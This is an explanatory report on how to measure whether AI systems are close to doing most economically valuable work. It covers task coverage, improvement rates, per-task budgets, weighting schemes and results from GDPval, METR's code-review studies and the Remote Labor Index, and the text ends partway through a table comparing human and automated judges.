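# How to judge whether AI is close to doing most economically valuable tasks

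## Breadth, speed and spending are different quantities

People who ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) is close to doing most paid work are often asking whether it meets the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, states its mission there as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other writers use different definitions. Ethan Mollick, for example, counts only intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, and points out that this excludes most actual jobs. The charter's definition still became the usual test, probably in part because a lot of money came to depend on it.

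For years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). "Most economically valuable work" is too vague a test for a contract, so the two companies looked for a firmer one. In December 2024 The Information reported that they had agreed to define AGI by profit, as the point when OpenAI had systems that could earn its early investors the maximum they were entitled to, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technical progress, which Willison takes to be the end of the AGI clause. None of the terms he quotes requires anyone to list economically valuable work and count how much of it a system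 can do.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). Only days earlier, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* identifies two parts of the definition: the system has to be capable across different kinds of work, and it has to do that work without a human directing every action.

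Both of those conditions concern what a system can do on a given day. The definition doesn't include the pace of improvement or the amount of money companies have invested, yet people who think the goal is near often argue from these. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, recalls that for years one of the clearest ways to convey that AI would soon overtake human intellect was a chart of its growing time horizon (roughly, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete). The chart may turn out to be good evidence that the goal is near, but it shows how fast AI is improving, and a further argument is needed to show how close that brings it to the goal.

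### Four quantities, in a kitchen

Suppose a restaurant has 40 dishes on its menu, and a trainee cook can make 10 of them well enough for the head chef to send out. Her coverage of the menu is 25%. Likewise, the *task coverage* of an AI system is the share of a stated set of work tasks that it can do to a stated standard at a given date. Without a set of tasks there is no share to calculate, a laxer standard gives the same system a higher figure, and the figure applies only to its date. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from early 2025, in effect criticizes forecasters for not specifying the set of tasks. They predict AI that can do everything people do, but hardly anyone has tried to describe what people do. The essay suggests that forecasters may have in mind only the abilities that are easy to measure.

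The *improvement rate* is the change in a measure of AI performance per unit of time. If the cook learns two new dishes a month, that is her rate, whether she already knows 10 dishes or 36. A rate also applies only to what was measured. If she has spent the spring on soups, her progress with them may be a poor guide to her progress with pastry.

People have long disagreed about how strongly rapid AI progress in a few fields predicts progress in the rest, and the economist Robin Hanson sets out the dispute in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*. If intelligence comes down to a few general abilities, a system that is superb at mathematics and coding should pick up most other work far more easily, and fast progress in those two fields is a sign of breadth to come. If intelligence is more like a large library of particular skills, developers will have to work field by field, and rapid gains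 in mathematics and coding could leave most jobs largely unchanged. Hanson favors something like the second view. The question is unsettled, which is a good reason to measure breadth directly where possible.

The *budget per task* is the money, computation or time that an AI system may use on one task. A trainee cook with twenty minutes and one set of ingredients might ruin a soufflé, but the same cook with an afternoon and six attempts might make a good one. AI companies can similarly raise a system's budget by letting it produce a long run of intermediate reasoning before it answers, or by letting it try again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls this inference-time scaling ("inference" is the use of a system after its training is over). The report lists it among the main sources of recent gains, so rising scores on a chart may well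 be partly due to a rising budget.

The last quantity is *development spending*, the money companies spend on chips, data centres, training and research to make better systems. In the restaurant, this is the cookery-school fees and the new ovens. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, describes OpenAI as "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", where "compute" means chips and the infrastructure around them. OpenAI will use some of that hardware to develop new systems and some to run existing ones for customers, so a chip purchase is not always purely development spending. This spending is an input, so it does not directly measure what the systems can do. Bengio and colleagues expect sustained investment to keep capabilities rising through 2030, but they are very unsure which capabilities will rise and whether today's shortcomings will go away.

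### Models, agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

A claim that AI has a coverage of 25% needs to specify what "AI" refers to.

A *model* is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions, text or images. Most current models learned to do this from large amounts of data, without a programmer writing out the rules. Few people use a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components.

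An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or code. If you ask an ordinary chatbot how to book a train, it gives you instructions. An agent opens the booking site, searches for the train, fills in the form and, if its user allows it, pays. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) singles out this ability to act directly on other systems as the important difference between agents and earlier AI that generated text or images. The ability also matters for paid work, because much of it consists of getting things done in software.

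A *scaffold* is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a paper on testing agents, defines it as the prompts, tools and control logic. Control logic is the code that decides what happens next, such as running the model again with the error message attached or stopping after fifty steps. Any result for an agent is therefore a result for a model and a scaffold together. ARC Prize, which runs a test of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, tested Astra under two set-ups. The model kept its reasoning from one move to the next in the first, and lost it after every move in the second. According to Business Standard, only the second is a fair comparison between companies.

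A *benchmark* is a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks, usually scored so that people can compare systems. Passing a driving test is real evidence that someone can drive, but mostly in the kinds of situations the test includes. Similarly, a benchmark score can be a good coverage figure for the benchmark's own tasks. Whether it is also a coverage figure for paid work depends on how those tasks were chosen, and many benchmarks consist of exam questions or programming puzzles that nobody does for a living.

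### Three invented systems

The table compares three made-up systems on the same 1,000 work tasks. Each task counts equally, and a fixed standard determines when a task is done.

| System | Budget per task | Tasks done, December 2025 | Tasks done, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | 50 | 100 |
| B | $2 | 550 | 600 |
| C | $2 | 300 | 300 |
| C, with a larger budget | $20 | not tried | 400 |

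A and B each gained 50 tasks over the year, a rate of five percentage points a year. But A covers 10% of the task set and B covers 60%, so if "most" means more than half, B already covers most of the tasks and A is far below that. Somebody who knew only the rate could not tell which was which, and might guess wrong if told that A's coverage doubled in a year while B's grew by about 9%.

System C has not improved. It still does the same 300 tasks at $2 a task, but its owner allowed $20 a task and got 400. A chart that left out the budget would show C gaining 100 tasks in a year, twice the pace of the other two systems. C does complete the extra tasks, but whether it can do them economically depends on what a person charges for them. If a person would charge $500 for each, $20 is far less. But an owner who cannot tell in advance which tasks need the larger budget has to pay $18 more on all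 1,000, which comes to $18,000 for 100 extra tasks, or $180 each.

Development spending does not appear in the table, and adding it would not change any entry. If A's maker had spent ten times as much as B's, A would still cover 10%. A forecast that A will improve faster next year because of the extra money may be reasonable, but it needs an argument about how spending affects performance.

A's 10% coverage doesn't show that the goal is remote, either. A has only two data points, which fit both steady growth and doubling exactly. If it keeps adding 50 tasks a year, it needs eight more years to reach half the task set. If it keeps doubling, it does 200 tasks next year, then 400, then 800, and passes half in the third year. To estimate a date, a forecaster needs both coverage and growth rate, and some reason to expect one curve rather than the other.

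### Who needs which number

A bookkeeper deciding whether to retrain needs to know how many of her own tasks AI can do for less than her wage, rather than an average across all occupations. She also needs the rate of improvement to judge how long she has. Even full coverage of her listed tasks would not quite settle the question, because most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that can be written down, as OpenAI concedes in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). Her employer cares more about the budget per task and about costs that the quoted price of running the model leaves out. OpenAI notes that its speed and cost figures exclude human oversight, repeated attempts and the work of fitting the model into a workplace. A firm that mistakes rapid improvement for present coverage may dismiss staff whose work the system cannot yet do, and one that mistakes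 low coverage for slow progress may sign a ten-year lease on a call centre it soon won't need. Governments have the hardest version of the problem, because they have to act on the whole economy and their measures take years. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early risks ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Development spending is the weakest guide of the four measures to whose job is at risk this year, though it is probably the first figure an energy ministry should ask for.

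A careful judge first writes down the claim, including its list of tasks, its standard and its date. She then finds out how much of that list AI systems have completed in tests, and allows for the tasks nobody has tested. Next, she uses the improvement rates to estimate how far AI still has to go. She then checks how much of the improvement came from larger budgets per task, and asks whether the development spending behind the rest is likely to continue and how much more improvement it is likely to buy. She reports her answer as a range, with the date of the evidence.

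## Deciding which tasks count and what counts as doing them

Two people can look at the same test results and disagree about whether AI can do most economically valuable work because they chose different task lists, weights or standards. Few of these choices have a right answer, but someone who makes them before seeing any results can't pick the ones that suit her conclusion.

### The task set

OpenAI's charter doesn't limit its definition to work at a computer. On a literal reading, a system that could do every desk job but no physical work might still fall short of "most". An assessment of remote jobs can reasonably leave out physical work, provided its conclusion covers only remote jobs too. Suppose computer work takes up 40% of all working hours in a country, and AI can do three quarters of it. AI can then do most computer work but only 30% of all work, and a headline could truthfully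 use either figure.

If the judge leaves out physical work, the result depends on whether she removes whole occupations or individual tasks. A nurse's job is mainly physical, but nurses spend part of each shift writing up notes. Removing physical occupations would exclude that note-writing, while removing only physical tasks would keep it.

Lists of tasks usually come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It divides American work into 1,016 occupations, 2,087 "detailed work activities" and 18,796 tasks, according to *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026). Software developers, for example, have 17 tasks, including analysing what users need, directing software testing, and modifying existing software to fix errors. Activities are broader than tasks, and several occupations can share the same activity. *Who Counts as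 Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) also lists 18,796 tasks but only 923 occupations, or about 20 tasks per occupation. Its occupation count is probably lower because the remaining occupation titles have no task lists of their own.

An O\*NET task is a kind of work, so testers can't simply give it to an AI system and mark the result. For example, "Modify existing software to fix errors" covers both a missing comma and a fault that takes a month to trace. A system that can fix the comma can do some of this task, but O\*NET gives no way to tell how much. Testers use the word "task" differently. For METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, a task is a self-contained piece of work that people can't easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times (METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has the full definition).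 Somebody therefore has to decide which pieces of work will represent each O\*NET task, and choosing too many easy ones would make coverage look high.

Mouchel and colleagues warn that a task's description may also make it sound suitable for AI when in practice the task depends on being in the room, reacting in real time, or taking responsibility for something serious. They try to allow for this by attaching six facts about working conditions to each task, such as how often the work involves face-to-face discussion and how much exactness matters. But O\*NET records these facts for whole occupations, so a surgeon's paperwork gets the same six facts as her operations.

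O\*NET lists the work Americans do now, but that work will change, partly because of AI. Suppose a country has 100 tasks in 2025 and AI learns to do 60 of them. Employers hand those 60 to AI, and the workers move to 40 new tasks that AI can't do. AI now covers 60% of the 2025 list, 43% of all current work (60 tasks of 140), and 0% of what people still do. That last figure could stay near zero however capable AI became, as long as people kept finding other things to do. It would matter to someone looking for a job, but it would be a poor measure of how close AI is to doing most of today's work. The simplest remedy is to measure AI against the list from a stated year and report the result for an updated list next to it.

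### Count, hours or wages

Once she has a list, the judge needs a weight for each task on it. The general formula is

coverage = total weight of the tasks the system can do ÷ total weight of all the tasks

Counting tasks means weighting them all equally. This is easy but hard to defend, because a task that a few hundred people do once a year then counts as much as one that millions do every morning.

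Weighting by hours fixes this if the hours are known. For each task, the judge needs the number of people in the occupation, how long they work, and the share of that time the task takes. O\*NET doesn't record that share directly, and Mouchel and colleagues describe how researchers have worked around this. Some give more weight to tasks that O\*NET marks as core to an occupation than to supplemental ones. Others asked Anthropic's model Claude to estimate the time. Mouchel and colleagues themselves use shares calculated from surveys that ask workers how relevant each task is and how often they do it. Hour weights are rough because none of these methods measures how long workers spend on a task, and a task that someone does every day may take only two minutes.

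Weighting by wages means multiplying the hours by the hourly wage for that work. This is probably the closest fit to "economically valuable", since a wage is what an employer will pay for the work. OpenAI used wages when it built GDPval, its test of professional work. According to Wan and colleagues, it took the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP and, within them, chose the 44 mainly knowledge-work occupations with the largest total pay. These are less than 5% of all occupations.

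Weighting tasks by wages gives zero weight to unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children. Wages also respond to AI. If AI gets good enough at translating to make it almost free, translators' pay will fall, translation will lose weight, and AI's coverage will drop. Fixing wages at a stated year, as with the task list, solves this second problem.

Anyone who judges AI by a benchmark score gives some subjects more weight than others, even without meaning to, because the benchmark's builders chose how many questions to write on each. Wan and colleagues cite a count in which mathematics, coding and similar topics take up 39.7% of benchmarking effort, although the related occupations account for only 3.5% of US jobs.

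Here is an invented example with 100 tasks in three groups. The last two rows give the coverage under each weighting.

| Group | Tasks | Share of hours | Share of wages | What the AI system can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20% | 30% | Does them unaided |
| B | 30 | 30% | 30% | Does them if a person edits the result |
| C | 20 | 50% | 40% | Fails |
| **Coverage, unaided** | 50% | 20% | 30% | Group A only |
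| **Coverage, with edits** | 80% | 50% | 60% | Groups A and B |

If "most" means more than half, the system doesn't do most of the work unaided under any of the weightings, although it is only one task short by count. With edits, it does most of the work by count and by wages, and exactly half by hours. Both 80% and 20% are arithmetically correct, so people can quote either one depending on whether they want to show that AI is close or far off.

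The count gives the highest figures here because the AI does the small tasks. A typical task takes 0.4% of all hours in group A and 2.5% in group C, about six times as much.

Real systems may well show the same pattern, because agents generally do worse on longer tasks, a tendency METR builds its measurements around. If the tasks that take up the most total hours are also long ones, counting tasks will tend to overstate how much of the work AI can do. But short tasks can also take up many hours, as in a call centre that handles thousands of short calls.

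Wages are the natural measure for a claim like the charter's, and hours are the natural measure for a question about jobs. A count of tasks is worth reporting only when neither is available.

### Work that needs a human edit

The other big gap in the table is between unaided work and work with edits. Group B is hard to score because the system has done something useful without doing the task. A judge could give it full credit, partial credit or none.

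Mouchel and colleagues had to make a similar choice. They study exposure, which they define as whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. A task scores 1 if a general AI system could do this directly, an intermediate score if the system would also need extra software, access to a company's internal systems, or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. They set the intermediate score at ½, following an influential set of ratings from 2023, but stress that there is no way to determine this number from data. With a score of ½, the version of their index that they adjusted to match actual use of Claude shows fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings do, but with a score of 0 it shows more.

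Half credit for group B would give coverage of 65% by count, 35% by hours and 45% by wages. Coverage by wages would then no longer qualify as "most", so it is better to report the figures with and without edits separately.

Even then, the figure with edits is a poor measure of how much human work is left. Suppose editing the AI's output on a group B task takes a third as long as doing the task from scratch. Group B makes up 30% of all hours, so people would still spend 10% of all hours editing. The AI would therefore free 40% of all hours, though its coverage with edits is 50%. Whether such a task is worth handing over depends on cost, which the report covers later.

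### Automatic tests and human reviewers

Whether a piece of work belongs in group A or group B can depend on how it is marked. Programmers often mark code with small test programs that check whether it gives the right output. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, is marked this way. METR has twice compared such tests with human review of the same AI-written code.

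The first comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 problems from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to solve each one, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried the problems without seeing the tests, and its code passed all the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. The researchers also read 15 of its attempts and judged that none was ready to use as it stood.

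Four of those 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar conventions. The researchers guessed that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took. They call these estimates very rough, and they don't run the projects themselves.

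The second comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger and used better judges. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects. The changes addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems and came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the oldest) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the newest). The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

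Maintainers' reviews are inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

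METR also checked whether the tests were rejecting good work by showing the maintainers 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of the 27 problems.

Anyone who reads a SWE-bench Verified score of 60% as "AI can resolve 60% of these problems unaided" should probably have cut it to something like 30% for the models of 2025. But not all the rejected changes belong in group C. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. Some rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but others had only faults of style and quality, and METR thinks better instructions could remove many of those. Newer models didn't always fail in milder ways. Maintainers accepted changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet much more often than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the newer model also produced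 more changes that passed the tests and still, in the maintainers' view, didn't work properly. The acceptance rate barely changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

The study also found that maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores. METR treats this as weak evidence, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that led the field at their release are included. The bigger worry is that the results are old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and METR's *Notes*, a running list of its shorter studies, includes no newer comparison of this kind up to 16 November 2026. The gap for today's models could be much smaller, so we can't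 confidently apply the 2025 discount to them.

### How often it has to work

An agent that does a task properly today may fail at it tomorrow, so the success standard also needs to include how often the agent must succeed.

Long tasks seem very hard to complete reliably. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at another, and no errors are corrected, the agent has about a 36% chance of getting all 20 steps right (0.95^20). At 99% per step, the chance is about 82%. To finish the whole task 95% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

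Agents can do long tasks without being nearly perfect at short ones, because they can notice and repair errors. An agent that writes code, for example, can run it, read the error message and try again. If an agent makes a mistake on 5% of the steps in a 20-step task but repairs four out of five of them, only 1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of finishing rises from 36% to 82%. This only works if something shows the agent that it has made a mistake and it can still undo the damage. An agent that has paid the wrong supplier may not find out, and may not be able to recover the money.

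Errors also tend to bunch together. An agent might make no mistakes on 95% of tasks but misunderstand the other 5% so badly that it gets every step wrong. It would be right on 95% of steps, like the agent above, but would finish 95% of its tasks instead of 36%.

METR has some evidence that an agent's successes and failures bunch by task. It predicted that an agent running GPT-5 would succeed half the time on tasks about 2 hours 17 minutes long, a length it calls the agent's time horizon. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

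The same agent therefore covers a third of these tasks if "done" means succeeding every time, and two thirds if it means succeeding at least once. Even the stricter standard is weaker than it sounds, because an agent with a true success rate of 90% will succeed on all six attempts more than half the time.

METR publishes time horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%, because measuring 99% would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and almost no faulty ones. If one task in a hundred has a broken marking scheme, a perfect agent can't score above 99%. The best evidence therefore covers levels of reliability that would be unacceptable in a job like payroll. How much this matters depends on how well the work is checked. An agent that is right four times in five can be good enough if a person reads each draft before using it. If nobody does, or if the mistakes are hard to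 spot, the agent needs to be far more reliable.

### Two forecasting groups and their definitions

Forecasters have to write down most of these choices, or nobody could tell whether a prediction came true. The choices differ widely between two often-quoted sets of forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that person's job. The system must do this in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The survey counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panel members agree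 that it has.

This is much stricter than "most". Suppose there are 100 desk occupations and AI reaches the required level in ten more each year. It would reach that level in most of them in the sixth year, but it wouldn't meet the Institute's definition of AGI until the tenth. If even one occupation took until the twentieth year, AI wouldn't meet the definition until then.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has separate questions for "weakly general" and "general" AI. Neither uses a list of paid work. The easier question, as originally worded in *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system that can pass a fairly undemanding Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), score 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding, do as well as a good student on the maths section of an American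 college entrance exam, and learn to explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Either a demonstration or a credible statement from the developers settles the question.

The harder question includes a two-hour conversation with judges told to ask difficult questions, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site. It also requires general skill with robots. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the robotics requirement may make this definition too strict, since AI could do remote jobs long before it had capable hands. The review also argues that the definition is too loose, because it includes nothing about long projects or new scientific ideas, and a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.

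Suppose a single system passes the easier conversation, the exams and the video game in 2028. In 2031 it meets all the requirements of the harder question, including the harder conversation and the robotics. In this scenario, it outperforms strong professionals in most desk occupations in 2035 and in the last of them in 2042, but at twelve times the human cost. The price falls far enough in 2044, and in 2045 most of the panel agrees that AGI exists. Metaculus would date the arrival of AI to 2028 or 2031, depending on the question, and the Institute would date it to 2045. If the robotics took much longer, the Institute's date could come before the one from Metaculus's harder question.

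The forecasts are also far apart. Sometime after mid-May 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey from April and May 2026 reports medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Those years assume that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median of 2050 gives very roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

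Definitions explain only part of the twenty-year gap. The forecasts also came from different people at different times, and 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts forecasters who are unusually keen on AI. Even forecasts on a single question can shift a good deal. In February 2026, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2033, more than two years later than the newer figure. The three-year gap between Metaculus's own two questions is better evidence of how much a definition can change a forecast, because many of the same people probably answered both.

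A 2023 survey of AI researchers, which 80,000 Hours also describes, shows a much larger effect. Their median forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 AI would do every task better or more cheaply than people. But they gave only a 20% chance by 2079 when asked about AI being able to automate every occupation. 80,000 Hours finds this puzzling, because occupations are just bundles of tasks, and suggests that the researchers may have pictured people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought very hard.

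## Tests on whole pieces of paid work

The most direct way to measure task coverage is to give AI systems complete pieces of professional work and have people judge the results. Two tests do this for many kinds of work, and their scores differ widely. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that human experts had judged its model GPT-5.2 to match or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, GPT-5.2 scored 2.5%. Either score alone could mislead a reader about how much desk work AI can do.

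### How GDPval works

US workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. GDPval counted an occupation as knowledge work if at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks were digital, so the list includes registered nurses, pharmacists and police supervisors as well as lawyers and software developers.

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) hired professionals from each occupation, with 14 years of experience on average, to write tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and a *deliverable*, the finished work the professional produced, such as a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan. Other professionals checked each task about five times on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Half take a professional four hours or less, and the longest takes 605 hours.

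To test a model, the researchers give it the request and the files, and it produces a deliverable without any feedback. Experts from the same occupation then compare this deliverable with the professional's. The deliverables are unlabeled so that the experts won't know which one a person made. However, they could sometimes guess, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

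Each comparison takes an expert over an hour on average, so the researchers ran comparisons on only 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. Each model tried all 220 three times and three experts graded every attempt, which gives nine comparisons per task for each model.

At the launch in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest. The experts rated 47.6% of its deliverables better than the professional's (a win) or equally good (a tie). GPT-5 scored 39.0%, and the older GPT-4o scored 12.5%. In a later update, the top model scored about 74% and GPT-5.2 scored 70.9%.

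### Reading a GDPval score

Claude Opus 4.1's score of 47.6% is how often its work beat or tied a professional's, not the share of tasks it can do. Suppose a second professional, exactly as good as the first, did all the tasks too. If the graders called 10% of the comparisons ties and split the others evenly, she would score only 55%, even though she can do the job as well as the first. A score in the fifties therefore suggests that a model's work is about as good as a professional's on average, but it doesn't measure how much of that work is good enough to use.

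Patwardhan and colleagues took GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's and asked other experts how bad they were. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in about 23% the expert judged GPT-5's work better than the professional's. The most common rating, which must account for nearly half, was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human version. GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, so if these ratings are right, about four fifths of its deliverables were usable.

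The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic, a category for mistakes like giving the wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. That is nearly 2% of everything GPT-5 produced.

A win can also mislead, because it may reflect better presentation rather than more accurate work. Claude Opus 4.1 was especially good at formatting documents and laying out slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Experts who compare two reports can reasonably prefer the clearer one, but they don't have to act on it, so they may not discover its errors. Pairs of experts also reached the same verdict only 71% of the time.

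OpenAI used wages to choose the occupations but gave each one the same number of tasks. As a result, concierges count as much as software developers in the overall score, although they account for a much smaller part of the economy.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, built a test from work that freelancers had already done (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They took the 64 categories of work on the freelance website Upwork and removed those that would be hard to test. They then advertised for freelancers in the remaining 43 categories and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers. After filtering these and adding a few from elsewhere, they ended up with 240 projects in 23 categories.

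Each project has a written brief, any files needed to do the work, and the professional's deliverable. The subjects include video, computer-aided design (CAD), graphic design, game development, audio, architecture and data analysis. A typical project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours, which raises the average to 28.9 hours. The projects total over 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000.

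An agent receives the brief and the files and has to finish the project without asking questions. Three human judges then compare its deliverable with the professional's. To pass the deliverable, a judge must find that "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work and that it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version does. The judges overlook minor omissions by the AI if the professional made similar ones. The majority decides, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

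The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval's experts, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers also checked the verdicts themselves, which provides better evidence. They reviewed every deliverable that the judges had passed, and two of them re-examined a random deliverable from each of 50 projects and found none that the judges had wrongly failed. With a sample of 50, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 5.8%, so the best launch score of 2.5% could be several points too low.

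Most of the failures at launch were clear. Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%, and some had more than one of these faults. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. In other projects, a house changed its appearance from one 3D view to the next. The judges needed only 11 minutes on average to reach a verdict. Mazeika and colleagues expect judging to get harder as the work improves, because subtler faults take longer to find.

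### The scores since launch

The table shows the best agent at launch and four later ones. The rates come from the test's public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the project counts and sampling errors are calculated from those rates.

| Agent | Projects passed, out of 240 | Automation rate | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 6 | 2.5% | ±2.0 points |
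| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% | ±2.5 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% | ±3.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% | ±3.5 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | ±4.6 points |

The sampling error shows how much the score might have differed with another 240 projects of the same kind. For a rate *p* on *n* projects, the usual 95% range is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For Fable 5, *p* is 0.158 and *n* is 240, so the range runs from about 11% to 20%. The five-project difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be luck, but Fable 5's 18-project lead over Opus 4.8 is probably too large to be luck. The formula gives only a rough range for a score as low as 2.5%, and it doesn't account for bias in how the makers chose the projects.

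Some reports give Fable 5 a slightly higher score, such as the 16.1% that the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the judges had scored 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Passing 35 of 218 gives 16.1%, and passing 38 of 240 gives 15.8%. The judges presumably scored the other 22 projects later and passed three of them.

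As of 23 July 2026, the leaderboard included no model newer than Fable 5, so it had no score for GPT-6 Astra. The best agents of December 2026 may well do better than 16%.

Better models explain only part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, because the Center for AI Safety also changed the set-up. At launch, one of the main scaffolds gave agents an hour per project by default. For the new results, reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, more money to spend and a desktop with over 30 professional programs. A second AI agent also reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The Center found that this reviewer improved the results, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. Separating the effect of the models from that of the set-up would require running an older model with the same help.

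Fable 5 still failed about five in six projects. The Center shows three of Fable 5's deliverables and says none would be accepted as finished work. For one, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier AI models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude.

Counting projects may also overstate how much of the work agents can do, as counting tasks did in the invented example earlier. At launch, Manus passed six projects, or 2.5%, but they were worth $1,720 of the $144,000 total, or 1.2%. With so few projects, the gap could be chance. If later agents also tend to succeed on the cheaper projects, their coverage by value will be lower than their automation rate.

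### The automated judge

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center tried replacing it with an AI agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. Human judges had already passed 3.3% of the work of four earlier agents overall, and the researchers adjusted the AI judge's pass mark until it passed about the same share. They then used the same pass mark to judge two newer models.

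| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
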